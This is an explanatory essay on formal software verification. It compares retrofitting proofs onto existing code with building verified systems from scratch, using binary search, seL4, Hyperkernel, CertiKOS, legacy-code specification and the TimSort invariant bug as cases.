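# Verifying existing code compared with building verified systems from scratch

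## What a proof about software consists of

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that software does what it should. A test checks whether a program gives the expected answer for one input, while a proof covers all inputs. Running more tests cannot achieve the same result. Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of the field, wrote in *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970) that trying every case of even a simple program "is apt to take millions of years".

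Researchers have completed such proofs for whole compilers and operating-system kernels. Most other software in use was written without one. Anyone who now wants a guarantee about it can either try to prove something about the existing code or write a new system and develop its proof alongside it.

Verifying software requires four things, whether the code already exists or is built from scratch. The first is a mathematical account of what each statement in the programming language does, including what happens when an addition gives a number too big to store. The second is a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do or must never do. The third is a proof that every execution of the code the language allows meets the specification. The fourth is the trusted base, which is everything the proof takes for granted, including the account of the language, the specification, the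 program that checked the proof and the hardware.

### Binary search and its contract

Binary search is a short algorithm that experts have often got wrong. It looks for a value, the key, in a sorted array. It checks the middle entry, discards the half where the key cannot be, and repeats. Here all variables are 32-bit signed integers, positions count from 0, and division drops the fraction:

```
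find(a, n, key):
    low  = 0
    high = n - 1
    while low <= high:
        mid = (low + high) / 2
        if a[mid] == key:  return mid
        if a[mid] <  key:  low  = mid + 1
        else:              high = mid - 1
    return -1
```

The specification of a single function is its contract: what callers must ensure, and what the function then guarantees. Beckert and Hähnle, in *Reasoning and Verification*, describe contracts as the standard way to specify what code does. One for `find` might read:

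```
callers ensure:       a has n entries, in increasing order
function guarantees:  either the result is a position in a that holds the key,
                      or the result is -1 and no position in a holds the key
```

Other contracts would also work. Marché and Filliâtre's *Binary search in C annotated in ACSL* uses one in which the guarantee about a key that is found holds even for unsorted arrays, and only the guarantee about a missing key depends on the order. The documentation for Go's library, which Viper's *Binary Search* tutorial turns into a contract, is stronger because it requires the function to return the earliest position of the key. Given the array 1, 1, 1 and the key 1, `find` returns position 1, the middle one. That result is correct under the contract above but a bug under Go's, so calling a function "correct" means little without naming the specification.

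A contract can also be too weak to be worth proving. If it required only that any position returned holds the key, a function that always returns −1 would satisfy it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification for cryptographic proof systems, counts the statement of a theorem as part of the trusted base because a checker will accept a valid proof of a misstated theorem, even though that proof does not establish the intended property.

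### The loop invariant

Most of the work in proving `find` goes into the loop, which may run any number of times. The usual device is an invariant, a statement that holds every time execution reaches a given point, here the top of the loop:

```
0 <= low,  high <= n - 1,  and every position k that holds the key
satisfies low <= k <= high
```

The argument is by induction. Before the first pass, `low` is 0 and `high` is n − 1, so the invariant holds. Suppose it holds at the top of some later pass, and that `mid` lies between `low` and `high`. Then `mid` is a valid position in the array, so reading it is safe. If the entry there is smaller than the key, so is everything to its left, because the array is sorted. The key can only be further right, so moving `low` to `mid + 1` keeps the invariant true. The other branch is symmetric. If the loop ends without finding the key, `low` has passed `high`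 and no position lies between them, so the key is not in the array and −1 is the correct answer.

The loop might still never end. In Communications of the ACM, Bertrand Meyer goes through a very similar invariant clause by clause, and he proves that the loop ends by using a loop variant, a whole number that decreases on every pass and cannot go below zero while the loop runs. The length of the remaining interval works as a variant. Its logarithm works too, and using it also proves that the search is fast.

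### How the proved program failed

The induction relied on `mid` lying between `low` and `high`, which seems too obvious to check. This is true for mathematical integers, but a 32-bit signed integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If a search has narrowed to `low` = 1,500,000,000 and `high` = 1,500,000,002, their sum should be 3,000,000,002. In Java it wraps around to −1,294,967,294. Half of that is −647,483,647, so the program tries to read the array at a negative position.

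Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, made this bug famous. Jon Bentley had proved the algorithm correct in *Programming Pearls* and tested it, but the flaw went unnoticed for two decades. Bloch's own version for Java's standard library also contained it for "nine years or so". A user had encountered it by May 2004. The bug report, OpenJDK's *JDK 5045582* (2004), describes a search through 1.1 billion bytes, all zero except the last. The search moves right five times, until `low` is 1,065,625,000 and `high` is 1,099,999,999. The next sum is 2,165,624,999, which is too large, so the program crashed with the index −1,064,671,149. Arrays of that size were, as Bloch says, inconceivable when Bentley wrote, which largely explains why testing never found the fault.

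Bentley's proof was correct as mathematics, but it treated the plus sign as addition of mathematical integers, and addition on a real machine can overflow. He was partly aware of this. In an earlier article of the same series in Communications of the ACM, Meyer quotes him calling the proof "still unfinished by some standards" because it did not rule out run-time errors such as overflow.

The meaning also changes between languages. The Java program stops with an error message, but the C standard leaves the result of a signed overflow undefined, so a C program may do anything afterwards. The repair that Bloch's post first suggested for C had this problem because it still added two signed numbers. He corrected it in 2008 after a reader pointed him to the clause in the standard.

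Either of two changes makes the proof possible. The programmer can rewrite the line to compute the midpoint as `low + (high - low) / 2`, which never exceeds `high`. Or the program can stay the same and the contract can limit the array to 1,073,741,824 entries, which keeps the original sum just within range but prevents callers from using larger arrays.

### Run-time errors and functional correctness

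A proof about software can give two different guarantees. Functional correctness means that the code does exactly what its specification says for every allowed input. Absence of run-time errors means that the code never crashes, overflows or accesses memory it should not, even if its results are wrong. For example, a search function whose whole body is `return -1` is useless but has no run-time errors. Bentley's program could crash even though its search logic was right.

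Prevosto (2014), in *Frama-C WP Tutorial*, makes the same distinction, putting valid memory accesses, overflow and division by zero under "safety" and treating functional properties separately. Safety needs hardly any specification, because a requirement such as "never read outside the array" is the same for every program and can be stated without knowing what a particular program is for. Strictly speaking, functional correctness on an accurate model of the machine includes safety, since a search that crashes has not returned the right answer. Many partial specifications fall between safety and full functional correctness. Leavens, Abrial and colleagues (2006), in *Roadmap for Enhanced Languages and Methods to Aid Verification*, give the example of proving only that a function returns a list as long as the one it received.

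### Kinds of tool

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof. The best known are Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean. Their logics can express the definition of a whole programming language, so "this program meets this contract" becomes an ordinary theorem. According to Beckert and Hähnle, proof assistants tend to need more human guidance than other tools. For example, a person would have to guide the assistant through the induction above.

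Annotation-based verifiers, such as VCC, Frama-C and Verus, automate much more. People write contracts and invariants into the source code, and the tool turns the annotated program into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. One formula for `find` states, falsely, that whenever `low` and `high` are positions in the array, their sum is at most 2,147,483,647. When Marché and Filliâtre tried to prove their annotated search with Frama-C, the overflow condition was the one they could not prove. Overflow checking may be optional, though. In Marché's *Binary Search, Java version*, a single line in the source file turns it on.

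Model checking explores every state that a system, or a simplified model of it, can reach. The common form for ordinary code is bounded model checking, which covers all executions up to a fixed size or number of loop iterations. CBMC, a bounded model checker for C, replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body. The CProver manual's *Understanding Loop Unwinding* describes an optional check that the number of copies was large enough. Without this check, CBMC can miss bugs that occur only in later iterations.

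To use such a tool on one function, an engineer writes a test harness, a small program whose calls to the code determine which uses are checked. A harness that calls `find` on an arbitrary sorted array of 16 entries needs five passes of the loop. The check would succeed with the faulty midpoint still in place, because with 16 entries the sum never exceeds 30. Code that interacts with an operating system or a device also needs an environment model, which stands in for everything outside the code being checked. A mistake in that model can hide a bug, as the small array does here.

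Abstract interpretation computes a safe over-estimate of all the values a program can reach. It tracks coarse properties, such as a variable's sign or range, instead of exact numbers. If the array has 1,000 entries, range analysis finds that `low` and `high` stay between 0 and 999 inside the loop, so their sum is at most 1,998 and `mid` is always a valid position. This proves that there is no overflow or out-of-bounds read, without anyone having to write an invariant. It does not prove that the search finds the key. An over-estimate can also include values that never occur, which leads to false alarms. Even so, Beckert and Hähnle report that engineers used Astrée, an abstract interpretation tool, to prove that the main flight-control programs on Airbus planes are free of run-time errors.

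### The trusted base in practice

Some trusted base always remains. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025), on drivers written in a language with a verified compiler, says its compiler proofs assume that the proof assistant HOL4 is sound, that the processor matches the official description of its instructions, and that the unverified linker correctly joins the compiled driver to other code.

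A test from April 2026 gives some idea of where errors remain in verified software. AI agents had written lean-zip, a compression program, with Lean proofs that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on the compiled program with automated testing tools. Over 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the verified code, but they did cause a crash in the part that reads archive headers, which had no proofs. They also exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code underneath every Lean program. The proofs relied on this runtime being correct. It added 24 to a requested size, and for sizes close to the 64-bit limit the sum wrapped around to a small number, the same kind of overflow as in the binary-search bug.

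Proof checkers have bugs too. Their designers try to confine the risk to a small core called the kernel. Mario Carneiro recounts that Lean's designers kept their kernel small partly because of periodic reports that Rocq had accepted unsound proofs. Even so, on July 28, 2026, Lean's developers repaired a kernel flaw that let a malicious program get a proof of "false" accepted, from which any theorem follows (Lean 2026). A separately written checker did not share the flaw, though it had recently had a different one. Exploiting the flaw took deliberate effort, so it matters most where whoever writes the proof might have a reason to cheat.

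### Legacy code, retrofit and building for proof

From here on, legacy code means code of any age that is already in use and was written without a formal specification and without verification in mind. A retrofit, or post-hoc verification, proves properties of code that already exists. Building for proof, also called greenfield verification, means designing code, specification and proof together from the start. Adding a contract and an invariant to Bloch's library routine after nine years of service would be a retrofit. Meyer's articles show building for proof on a small scale. He starts from the invariant and works out what the loop body must look like to preserve it. Awkward details, such as why one branch needs `mid + 1` and not `mid`, follow from this.

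Dijkstra had drawn the distinction by 1970. He wrote that a programmer who leaves the proof until the program is complete "can indeed expect severe troubles", whereas one who produces both together will spend less effort than programming alone would have taken. He offered no measurements for the second claim. He proposed looking for the kind of program that people can reason about, instead of for ways to prove arbitrary given programs correct.

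That does not help with programs already running. In *Verification for legacy programs*, a talk at a conference on verified software in Zürich, Ernst (2005) agreed with Dijkstra that in the long run programs should be written with verification in mind, which makes them easier to verify. But he argued that not all programs will be written this way, and that the pressing task for now is to verify the legacy code on which today's computing infrastructure runs. He suggested specification inference, a machine-learning technique that derives a likely specification from an existing program, which a proof assistant or an automatic prover can then take as its goal.

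Ernst still saw retrofitting as a stopgap, but Cuoq (2013), in *The case for formal verification of existing software*, treated it as more nearly equal to building from scratch. Cuoq was replying to a post in praise of systems verified from scratch, and he named the CompCert compiler, the seL4 microkernel and the Quark web browser as examples. He granted that people who build from scratch could by then verify something as large as a compiler or a microkernel. But someone who verifies existing software can start with a component that millions already use, and those users get the verified version without having to do anything. It compiles with the same compilers and fits into the same devices. His example was PolarSSL, a library for encrypted connections, on which he expected to spend one person-month, whereas the other three had been full research projects.

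The comparison of effort makes verifying existing code look somewhat better than it should. Cuoq acknowledged that the PolarSSL work aimed mainly to show the absence of undefined behaviour, C's term for errors such as signed overflow, and only for one identified pattern of use. CompCert and seL4 come with proofs of functional correctness. The person-month spent on PolarSSL therefore gave a weaker guarantee, though for code that far more people were running.

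## Designing a system so that it can be proved

The seL4 microkernel, one of Cuoq's examples, shows what designers change when they plan from the start to prove a system correct. An operating system's kernel has complete control of the hardware, so a fault in it can damage anything on the machine. A microkernel keeps only the code that needs such control, mainly for switching between programs, managing memory and passing messages. Drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. In July 2009 a team in Sydney completed a proof that seL4's C code does what its specification says. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) wrote in *seL4* that, to their knowledge, this was the first proof of functional correctness for a complete general-purpose kernel.

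### A prototype in Haskell

Kernel developers tend to work upwards from the hardware and will change an interface to make the code faster, while people who write proofs tend to work downwards from a simple model. Elphinstone, Klein and colleagues explain in *Kernel Development for High Assurance* why they did not write a kernel first and prove it afterwards. Low-level code does not make clear what it is supposed to do, especially if it contains bugs, so extracting a model from a finished kernel can be extremely difficult. By then it is also too late for the model to influence the design.

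The team instead wrote a prototype in Haskell, a functional language in which side effects, such as changing a global variable, are visible in the program text. The prototype could run real application programs on a simulated processor before seL4 ran on hardware. The team also translated it into Isabelle, at first by hand and later automatically, and used the result as a formal model. The translation exposed faults. Isabelle's logic requires every function to terminate, and while proving that the functions did, the team found a rare case in which sending a message could take unlimited time.

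The designers could use only the part of Haskell that the translator handled. Klein, Derrin and Elphinstone write in *Experience Report* that "How would we write this in Haskell?" became a topic in design discussions, and that the designers came to favour ideas that were easy to formalise.

The team never intended to ship the Haskell prototype, because a Haskell program needs a run-time system much larger than seL4 itself, with a garbage collector that does not suit real-time use. They rewrote the kernel by hand in C, producing 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembler. This took only about two person-months, because they had already made most of the decisions while writing the 5,700 lines of Haskell.

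### Refinement down to C

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel, which differ in how much detail they specify. For example, the scheduler chooses which program thread runs next. The abstract specification lets it pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread. In the executable specification, which is translated from Haskell, it searches a set of queues from highest to lowest priority and takes the first ready thread. The C code does the same with linked lists and pointers.

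One description of a system refines a more abstract one if it allows only behavior that the abstract one also allows. For example, a description that requires the scheduler to pick the ready thread with the highest priority refines one that lets it pick any ready thread. A description that sometimes let the scheduler pick a blocked thread would not refine it.

To prove refinement for every execution, the team chose a relation R that holds when a concrete state s and an abstract state σ represent the same situation. They then proved the following for every possible step:

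```
if    R(σ, s) holds and the concrete system can step from s to s'
then  the abstract system can step from σ to some σ' such that R(σ', s') holds
```

If the two systems start in related states, induction extends this to executions of any length, much as it did for the loop invariant of binary search. The C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract one, so the C code refines the abstract specification too. The proof places no limits on what user programs do, so it also covers malicious ones.

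Once the C code is proved to refine the abstract specification, many properties proved about the specification also hold for the code, and the specification is only a third as long. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, report that proving integrity, meaning that programs cannot change data without permission, took 7.4 person-months. They estimated that a proof directly on the source code would have taken about ten times as long. Confidentiality was harder because refinement does not automatically preserve it. If the specification lets the scheduler pick any ready thread, an implementation could base its choice on a secret and so reveal it. The team spent 18.5 person-months removing such open choices from the specification and updating the proofs.

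### Design choices made for the proof

The seL4 team proved more than 150 invariants, which took about 80% of the effort in the first refinement, from the abstract to the executable specification. An invariant about a global data structure takes a lot of work to prove because it concerns the whole kernel. For example, if the scheduler keeps threads in a linked list, the proof must show that no pointer operation anywhere else can damage that list. Many of seL4's design choices keep such invariants few or simple.

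The largest concession was limiting concurrency. Inserting an entry into a linked list briefly breaks the list, which is harmless unless other code runs at that moment. The verified kernel therefore ran on a single processor and handled one event at a time with interrupts mostly switched off. Deleting an object could take arbitrarily long, so during deletion the kernel checked for waiting interrupts at a few chosen points. If it found one, it recorded its progress, left the operation and restarted it later.

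This made the kernel slower to respond. In 2014 Klein and colleagues put the longest possible delay before seL4 handled an interrupt at 481 microseconds, although the longest they had observed was 95. They thought a delay of about 60 was achievable if the kernel didn't have to be proved, compared with 41 for the commercial system QNX. That would have required many more points where the kernel could be interrupted, and most of the extra invariants would have been difficult and a lot of work to prove.

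Part of memory management also moved out of the kernel. An authorised application gives seL4 a region of free memory and requests a particular object in it. The kernel checks that the object fits inside the region and overlaps nothing else. The proof has to show that this mechanism works, but not that the application's plan for using memory is sensible. All drivers except a simple timer driver moved out as well.

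The programmers also gave up parts of C, including `goto`, calling functions through pointers, and letting one case of a `switch` statement fall through to the next. The most far-reaching rule forbade taking the address of a local variable, which C programmers commonly do so that a function can return a large result. This rule let the proof treat local variables as separate from the rest of memory. Someone verifying existing C has to support such features or rewrite the code that uses them.

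Sending a message took 224 processor cycles in 2009, compared with 206 in a comparable kernel that used hand-written assembler. The proof did not yet cover the 224-cycle version. When the team verified it, they found a few faults in rare cases, and fixing them raised the figure to 259. Further optimisation reduced it to 227, while the best unverified version took 188.

The verifiers could also ask for changes. The first refinement led to about 200 changes in the executable specification and 300 in the abstract one. About half dealt with bugs, and the rest made the proof easier. Klein and colleagues say that being able to rearrange code in discussion with its designers was essential to finishing in time. A team verifying existing code that others maintain usually has less freedom to do this.

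Testing and early use had found 16 defects, and the second refinement, down to C, uncovered 144 more. Most were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. For example, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is active, but the code checked for zero in one place. None of the 144 was a flaw in an algorithm, because the first refinement had already dealt with the design.

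### What seL4 cost

The sources give seL4's cost as 11, 20 or 22 person-years because they count different parts of the project. The breakdown by Klein and colleagues from 2014 reconciles the figures:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Haskell prototype, including design and documentation | 2.0 |
| C code | 0.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9.0 |
| Abstract and executable specifications | 0.5 |
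| First refinement proof | 8.0 |
| Second refinement proof | 3.0 |
| Total | 22.7 |

The figure of 11 covers only the two refinement proofs. The total is about 20 with the specifications and general tools, and about 22 with the kernel itself included. In 2009 the proof was 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or roughly 23 for each line of C. By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines, partly because the team had added security proofs.

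The team expected a second kernel to take much less work because the tools and methods now existed. They estimated six person-years for the proof and eight for the whole project. SLOCCount, which estimates development effort from code size, puts writing seL4 without any proof at four person-years, half the team's estimate for the whole project. The team already knew the method better than anyone else, so a new team would probably need more time than they forecast.

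They also compared their costs with those of security certification. The whole project cost $362 per line of code, and they expected a second kernel to cost $127 per line. In 2009 they quoted an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line for a high certification level, but in 2014 they gave $1,000 for the same level. The proof is cheaper than certification by either figure, but the ratio between the two costs is ten times smaller with the later one.

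### Hyperkernel: an interface that a solver can check

People had to guide Isabelle through the seL4 proof. In *Hyperkernel*, Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues (2017) redesigned a kernel's interface so that an automatic solver could do that work instead. They started from xv6, a small Unix-like teaching system.

Hyperkernel's main example is `dup`, an operation that gives a program a second number for a file it already has open. Standard Unix requires the lowest unused number, so the kernel has to make sure that every lower number is taken, and this work grows with the size of the program's table of open files. In Hyperkernel, the program proposes a number and the kernel only checks whether it is free. The team redesigned the rest of the interface in the same way, until each of its 50 operations took at most a small, fixed number of steps.

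The verifier can then unroll every loop completely, as CBMC tries to do, without missing any execution. The solver Z3 checks the whole kernel in about 15 minutes on an eight-core machine. Allowing a hundred times as many memory pages did not noticeably change that time.

The team wrote two specifications. One describes each operation in detail, and the other states general properties, such as that a file's usage count equals the number of references to it. The second specification exposed a mistake that a proof against the detailed one alone would have missed, because the detailed specification and the C code both contained it. To see whether a slot in the file table was free, some operations checked its usage count and others checked its type, and the two did not always agree.

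Hyperkernel took several researchers about a year, most of which they spent trying out designs and proof techniques. Once these were settled, one researcher could verify a new system call within an hour, as long as the general properties stayed the same. But Hyperkernel has no threads, shared memory pages or Unix file permissions, and it runs on one processor. Unverified libraries outside the kernel handle complicated operations such as `fork`, which copies a running program. The proof also doesn't show that every waiting program eventually gets to run.

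To assess the benefit of verification, the team looked at eight bugs that xv6's developers had fixed over 18 months. The verifier and a check at start-up would have prevented five of them in Hyperkernel. The other three were in code for loading programs, which Hyperkernel runs outside the kernel, where similar bugs could still occur but could not harm the kernel. Nelson and colleagues warn that naively applying their approach to an existing kernel is unlikely to scale, because the automation depends on careful design of the interface.

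### CertiKOS: concurrency in layers

seL4 and Hyperkernel avoided proofs about several processors running kernel code at once. Gu, Shao and colleagues (2019) tackled such proofs in *Building Certified Concurrent OS Kernels* with CertiKOS, a framework for Rocq. They used it to build and verify mC2, a kernel of 6,500 lines of C and assembler in which processors share data protected by many separate locks.

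CertiKOS divides the kernel into layers, each of which hides the details of the one below. One of the lowest contains a ticket lock. To acquire the lock, a processor takes the next number and waits until a "now serving" counter reaches it. The CertiKOS team proved that this code behaves like a single indivisible operation, "acquire the lock". Proofs about higher layers use only that operation, without reference to ticket numbers.

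Other processors may act at any moment, so each proof models their actions as a list of outside events. The proof also includes assumptions about those events, for instance that a processor holding the lock releases it within a fixed number of steps. These assumptions let the team treat the code on one processor almost like an ordinary sequential program. They then proved that the code on each processor satisfies the assumptions made about it in the other proofs, which let them combine the separate proofs.

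The first version of the ticket lock passed all its tests but had an overflow bug, as binary search did. A processor waited only while the number being served was smaller than its own ticket. After ticket 4,294,967,295, the counter wraps around to 0. No number is smaller than 0, so a processor with ticket 0 would take the lock immediately, even if another processor still held it. The team found this only when they tried to prove the lock correct.

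The concurrent parts took about two person-years, on top of two for an earlier sequential kernel. The guarantee extends to assembly code because the team used a version of the CompCert compiler, whereas seL4's original proof covered only the C code. But the kernel had no verified storage system, and the proof did not cover the bootloader or some drivers. It also assumed that all processors see certain memory operations in the same order, which is stricter than what x86 processors guarantee. Gu and colleagues believed the proof would still hold under a more accurate model but had not yet shown it.

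### What the proofs rule out, and what they assume

The best argument for designing a system to be proved is how many kinds of failure a finished proof rules out. The shorter version of *seL4* in Communications of the ACM lists what follows from its proof. If the assumptions hold, nobody can inject code into the kernel or overflow its buffers. The kernel never follows a null pointer, leaks memory or gets stuck in an endless loop, whatever arguments a program passes to it. An attacker would have to look for a false assumption or a mistake in the specification, because the proof shows that the kernel's roughly 7,500 lines of C follow that specification.

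The original proof, though, assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the assembly code, the handling of memory caches and about 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists later proofs for ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V that the compiled kernel matches its C source, so on those processors the guarantee no longer depends on the compiler.

The specification remains part of the trusted base on every processor, and the seL4 project warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

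Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs that such proofs had missed. They examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers. All three came with machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs:

- Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk. Verdi's server, for example, assumed that one read from the network would return a client's entire request, and it crashed when only part of one arrived. Chapar assumed that the network never delivered a message twice, so a duplicate could overwrite newer data with old.
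- Three were in the verification tools. Two of these could make IronFleet's tools accept incorrect programs.
- Two were in specifications. IronFleet's did not guarantee that the system would carry out each request exactly once.

In more than eight months of searching, the researchers found no bugs in the protocols by which the servers coordinate, despite looking specifically for them. Mature unverified systems have many such bugs, so this is good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied. But three prototypes are a small sample, and the researchers concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed faults elsewhere in the trusted base. The bugs they found were mostly in a few hundred lines that connect verified code to everything else, which makes those lines the obvious place to test. The crash in lean-zip's unproved header reader fits this pattern.

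### Where seL4 stands in 2026

Moving seL4 to a new type of processor means adapting the proofs as well as the code. Proofcraft, a company that works on the seL4 proofs, has done this for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture. It finished the proof of functional correctness in 2024 and the proof of integrity in 2025. On August 21, 2026, it announced a proof of confidentiality, which shows that a program running on seL4 cannot use the kernel to learn information without authorisation (Proofcraft, 2026). This completed the security proofs for AArch64, 17 years after the original proof for an older Arm processor. The AArch64 proofs still rest on stated assumptions, and Trustworthy Systems lists no proof of correct compilation for AArch64.

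In June 2026 Proofcraft also finished verifying the MCS version of seL4 on RISC-V. MCS stands for mixed-criticality systems, in which critical and less critical programs share a processor.

### A proof checker built by AI

By 2026, AI agents were also building new systems together with their proofs. Besides lean-zip, one example is con-leche, a kernel for the Lean proof assistant. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes it as the first Lean kernel both written in Lean and proved consistent. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the program and its proof under what de Moura calls "heavy supervision" by Joachim Breitner, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean.

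The theorem is that any definitions and proofs con-leche accepts have a model in set theory, meaning a mathematical structure in which they are all true. Con-leche should therefore never accept a proof of "false", which the official kernel did before it was repaired in July. The guarantee did not make con-leche slower. It checks Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

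The theorem assumes that set theory is consistent, and its proof relies on the official Lean kernel, which checked it. Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, where the lean-zip test had found a memory error. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and then proved that the translation, con-ron, refines con-leche's checking algorithm, just as seL4's C code refines its specification. Users can run both checkers on a proof, and de Moura thinks the same bug is very unlikely to exist in both the Lean and the Rust compiler or runtime.

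## Writing a specification for code that has none

The seL4 team designed code and specification together and could change either during the proof. Someone who retrofits a proof starts with finished code and usually has no precise statement of what it should do. Beckert, Bormer and Grahl (2016), in *Deductive Verification of Legacy Code*, call writing specifications the main bottleneck in verification. They had worked on two existing systems, using VCC for PikeOS, a commercial microkernel for embedded devices, and KeY, a verifier for Java, for the electronic voting system sElect.

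Specifications are often longer than the code they describe. Beckert and colleagues cite ratios from three earlier projects: 3 to 1 in tokens (words and symbols), 4 to 1 in lines of code, and almost 11 to 1 in lines of proof script. The units differ, so the ratios cannot be compared with each other, but in all three projects people wrote far more for the proof than for the program.

### Why old code is hard to specify

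Beckert and colleagues give three reasons why legacy code is hard to verify. Writing a specification is harder after the code is finished than alongside it, old programs are often badly divided into modules, and their coding style can require people to guide the prover by hand.

Someone specifying existing code has to recover facts that the original programmers knew but left implicit. For example, PikeOS has a system call that changes the priority of the running thread. According to the manual, it "returns the current thread's priority before setting it to newprio". The kernel can interrupt the call partway, and another thread may then change the priority before the call has recorded the old value. A contract stating that the call returns the thread's priority at the moment of the call would therefore be false, even though most readers would take the manual to mean this.

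PikeOS also shows that sensible engineering can divide code in a way that makes a proof harder. Its developers kept each C function simple to make the code easy to maintain and certify. The kernel's behavior therefore comes from many small functions that change the same data structures. Each function's contract depends on invariants about the shared data, so an engineer has to study several functions to find the right contract for one.

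The voting system is an example of code written in a style that is awkward to verify. Its server publishes each candidate's vote total once everyone has voted. The method `getResult` returns null if the result is not ready. Otherwise it copies the totals into a new array, builds a string with a line for each candidate, and converts the string to bytes. The copying loop needs its own invariant, although the copy serves no purpose. The string is a bigger problem because proofs about strings are extremely difficult, even in tools that support them. Beckert and colleagues replaced the method with one line that returns either the array of totals or null. This made the proof much easier, but the proof no longer covered the original server's formatting code.

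### Sources for a specification

An engineer can look for the intended behavior in several places, each of which leaves something out:

- Manuals and standards describe what the code is for, but in ordinary language. They often omit rare cases and effects of concurrency.
- Comments sometimes contain the very invariant that a proof needs. Usually nobody has checked them against the code.
- Tests give the right answer for particular inputs and leave all other inputs open. Engineers can generalise them, for instance by turning fuzz tests, which run code on random inputs, into specifications.
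- Recorded executions show what was true whenever the program ran. Daikon, a tool by Ernst and others, proposes likely invariants from such records. As Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, point out, the quality of the result depends heavily on the tests. If nobody ever ran `find` on more than 1,000 entries, a limit of 1,000 would look like part of its contract.
- The calling code shows which arguments callers pass, what they check first and how they use the result. But if a function is public, callers outside the program may use it differently.
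- An earlier version of the program can serve as the specification for a new one. In regression verification, engineers prove that both versions behave the same. This works best when the versions differ little, and any bug in the old version becomes a requirement for the new one.

The code records every detail of what the program does, but not which details are intended. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agentic Model Checking* that a contract inferred only from a function's body can encode a bug as intended behavior.

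### Dividing the work into concerns

The requirements for a whole system rarely mention limits of the implementation, such as the largest array a function can handle. An engineer who starts from those requirements and works down to individual functions may discover a limit only during a proof, and then has to add it to many contracts and repeat every proof that used them.

Starting with the smallest functions avoids much of this repetition, because their contracts can be precise from the beginning. But this approach takes a lot of work, and much of the precision may be useless. For example, requiring callers to stay within an array's bounds is easier than specifying what happens if they do not. Engineers who work from the bottom up do not yet know whether any caller will go out of bounds, so they tend to specify that case too.

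Beckert and colleagues therefore recommend starting in several places at once and revising in short rounds until the lower-level code guarantees what the higher levels require. They divide the work into "concerns", each containing some code and part of its specification. An engineer can split a concern further, hide its details behind a simpler description, or replace its code or specification with a version that is easier to verify. Eventually engineers must deal with each concern directly, through a full proof, a bounded check, a set of tests or an explicit assumption that the code is correct, which adds that code to the trusted base.

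The voting system's code for counting votes called a logger in many places. Proving that logging never affects the count would have taken a lot of work. The team instead used program slicing, an automatic analysis that removes statements that cannot affect a chosen result, and verified the smaller program. This proof holds for the original code only if the slicing was correct.

*Dissect-and-Restore* (Wang, Guanciale and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to temporarily change how a program is divided into modules. Its system, Prometheus, uses a language model to split complicated code, such as nested loops, into small functions and prove them correct. It then transfers the proof back to the original program. On a set of difficult tasks, this raised the share of verified programs from 68% to 86%. The researchers supplied the specifications, so Prometheus addresses bad modularity but not missing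 specifications.

Beckert and colleagues concede that rewriting a system may take less effort than retrofitting verification to the existing code if its full functional behavior must be proved. But they think rewriting is rarely the best option. The new code would also have to be as fast and as easy to maintain as the old, and much of what the developers know about the old code would become worthless. A full proof is often unnecessary anyway, because only a few properties or a small part of the system matter.

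### TimSort and the invariant in its comments

TimSort is a sorting algorithm that Tim Peters designed for Python in 2002 and that Java later adopted. It divides an array into runs, which are stretches already in order, and gradually merges them. It keeps the lengths of the waiting runs on a stack, a list that grows and shrinks at one end. According to comments in the Java code, merging restores an invariant after each new run:

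```
length[i] > length[i+1] + length[i+2]
length[i] > length[i+1]
```

The run lengths therefore grow quickly from the end of the stack towards its start, so even a huge array should produce only a few waiting runs. Java's developers relied on this when they reserved 40 places for the stack.

de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections*, tried to prove the invariant and found that it can fail. Suppose that the program has just added a run of length 30:

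```
before merging:  120   80   25   20   30
after merging:   120   80   45   30
```

The run of length 25 is shorter than 20 + 30, so the program merges it with the run of length 20 to make a run of length 45. It then checks the last three lengths and stops, because 80 is more than 45 + 30 and 45 is more than 30. It doesn't check the length before those three, so it doesn't detect that 120 is less than 80 + 45.

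TimSort still sorts correctly when the invariant fails, but its stack can grow longer than the designers expected. The team built an array of 67,108,864 entries that needed 41 places on the stack, and Java's sort method crashed. After an earlier bug report, Java's developers had enlarged the stack for medium-sized arrays from 19 places to 24, but nobody noticed that the invariant was false.

de Gouw and colleagues proposed checking one more run, which restores the invariant. Python and Android repaired the code in this way, with a variation in Android's case. Java's developers instead reserved more places, up to 49, using a worst-case analysis that the team had done by hand. Auger, Jugé and colleagues (2018), in *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort*, then found an input that needs 50. The analysis relied on a lemma that the invariant cannot fail for two neighbouring runs, and the lemma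 was wrong. The team had used KeY to check the proof of the repaired algorithm, but nobody had checked the lemma by machine.

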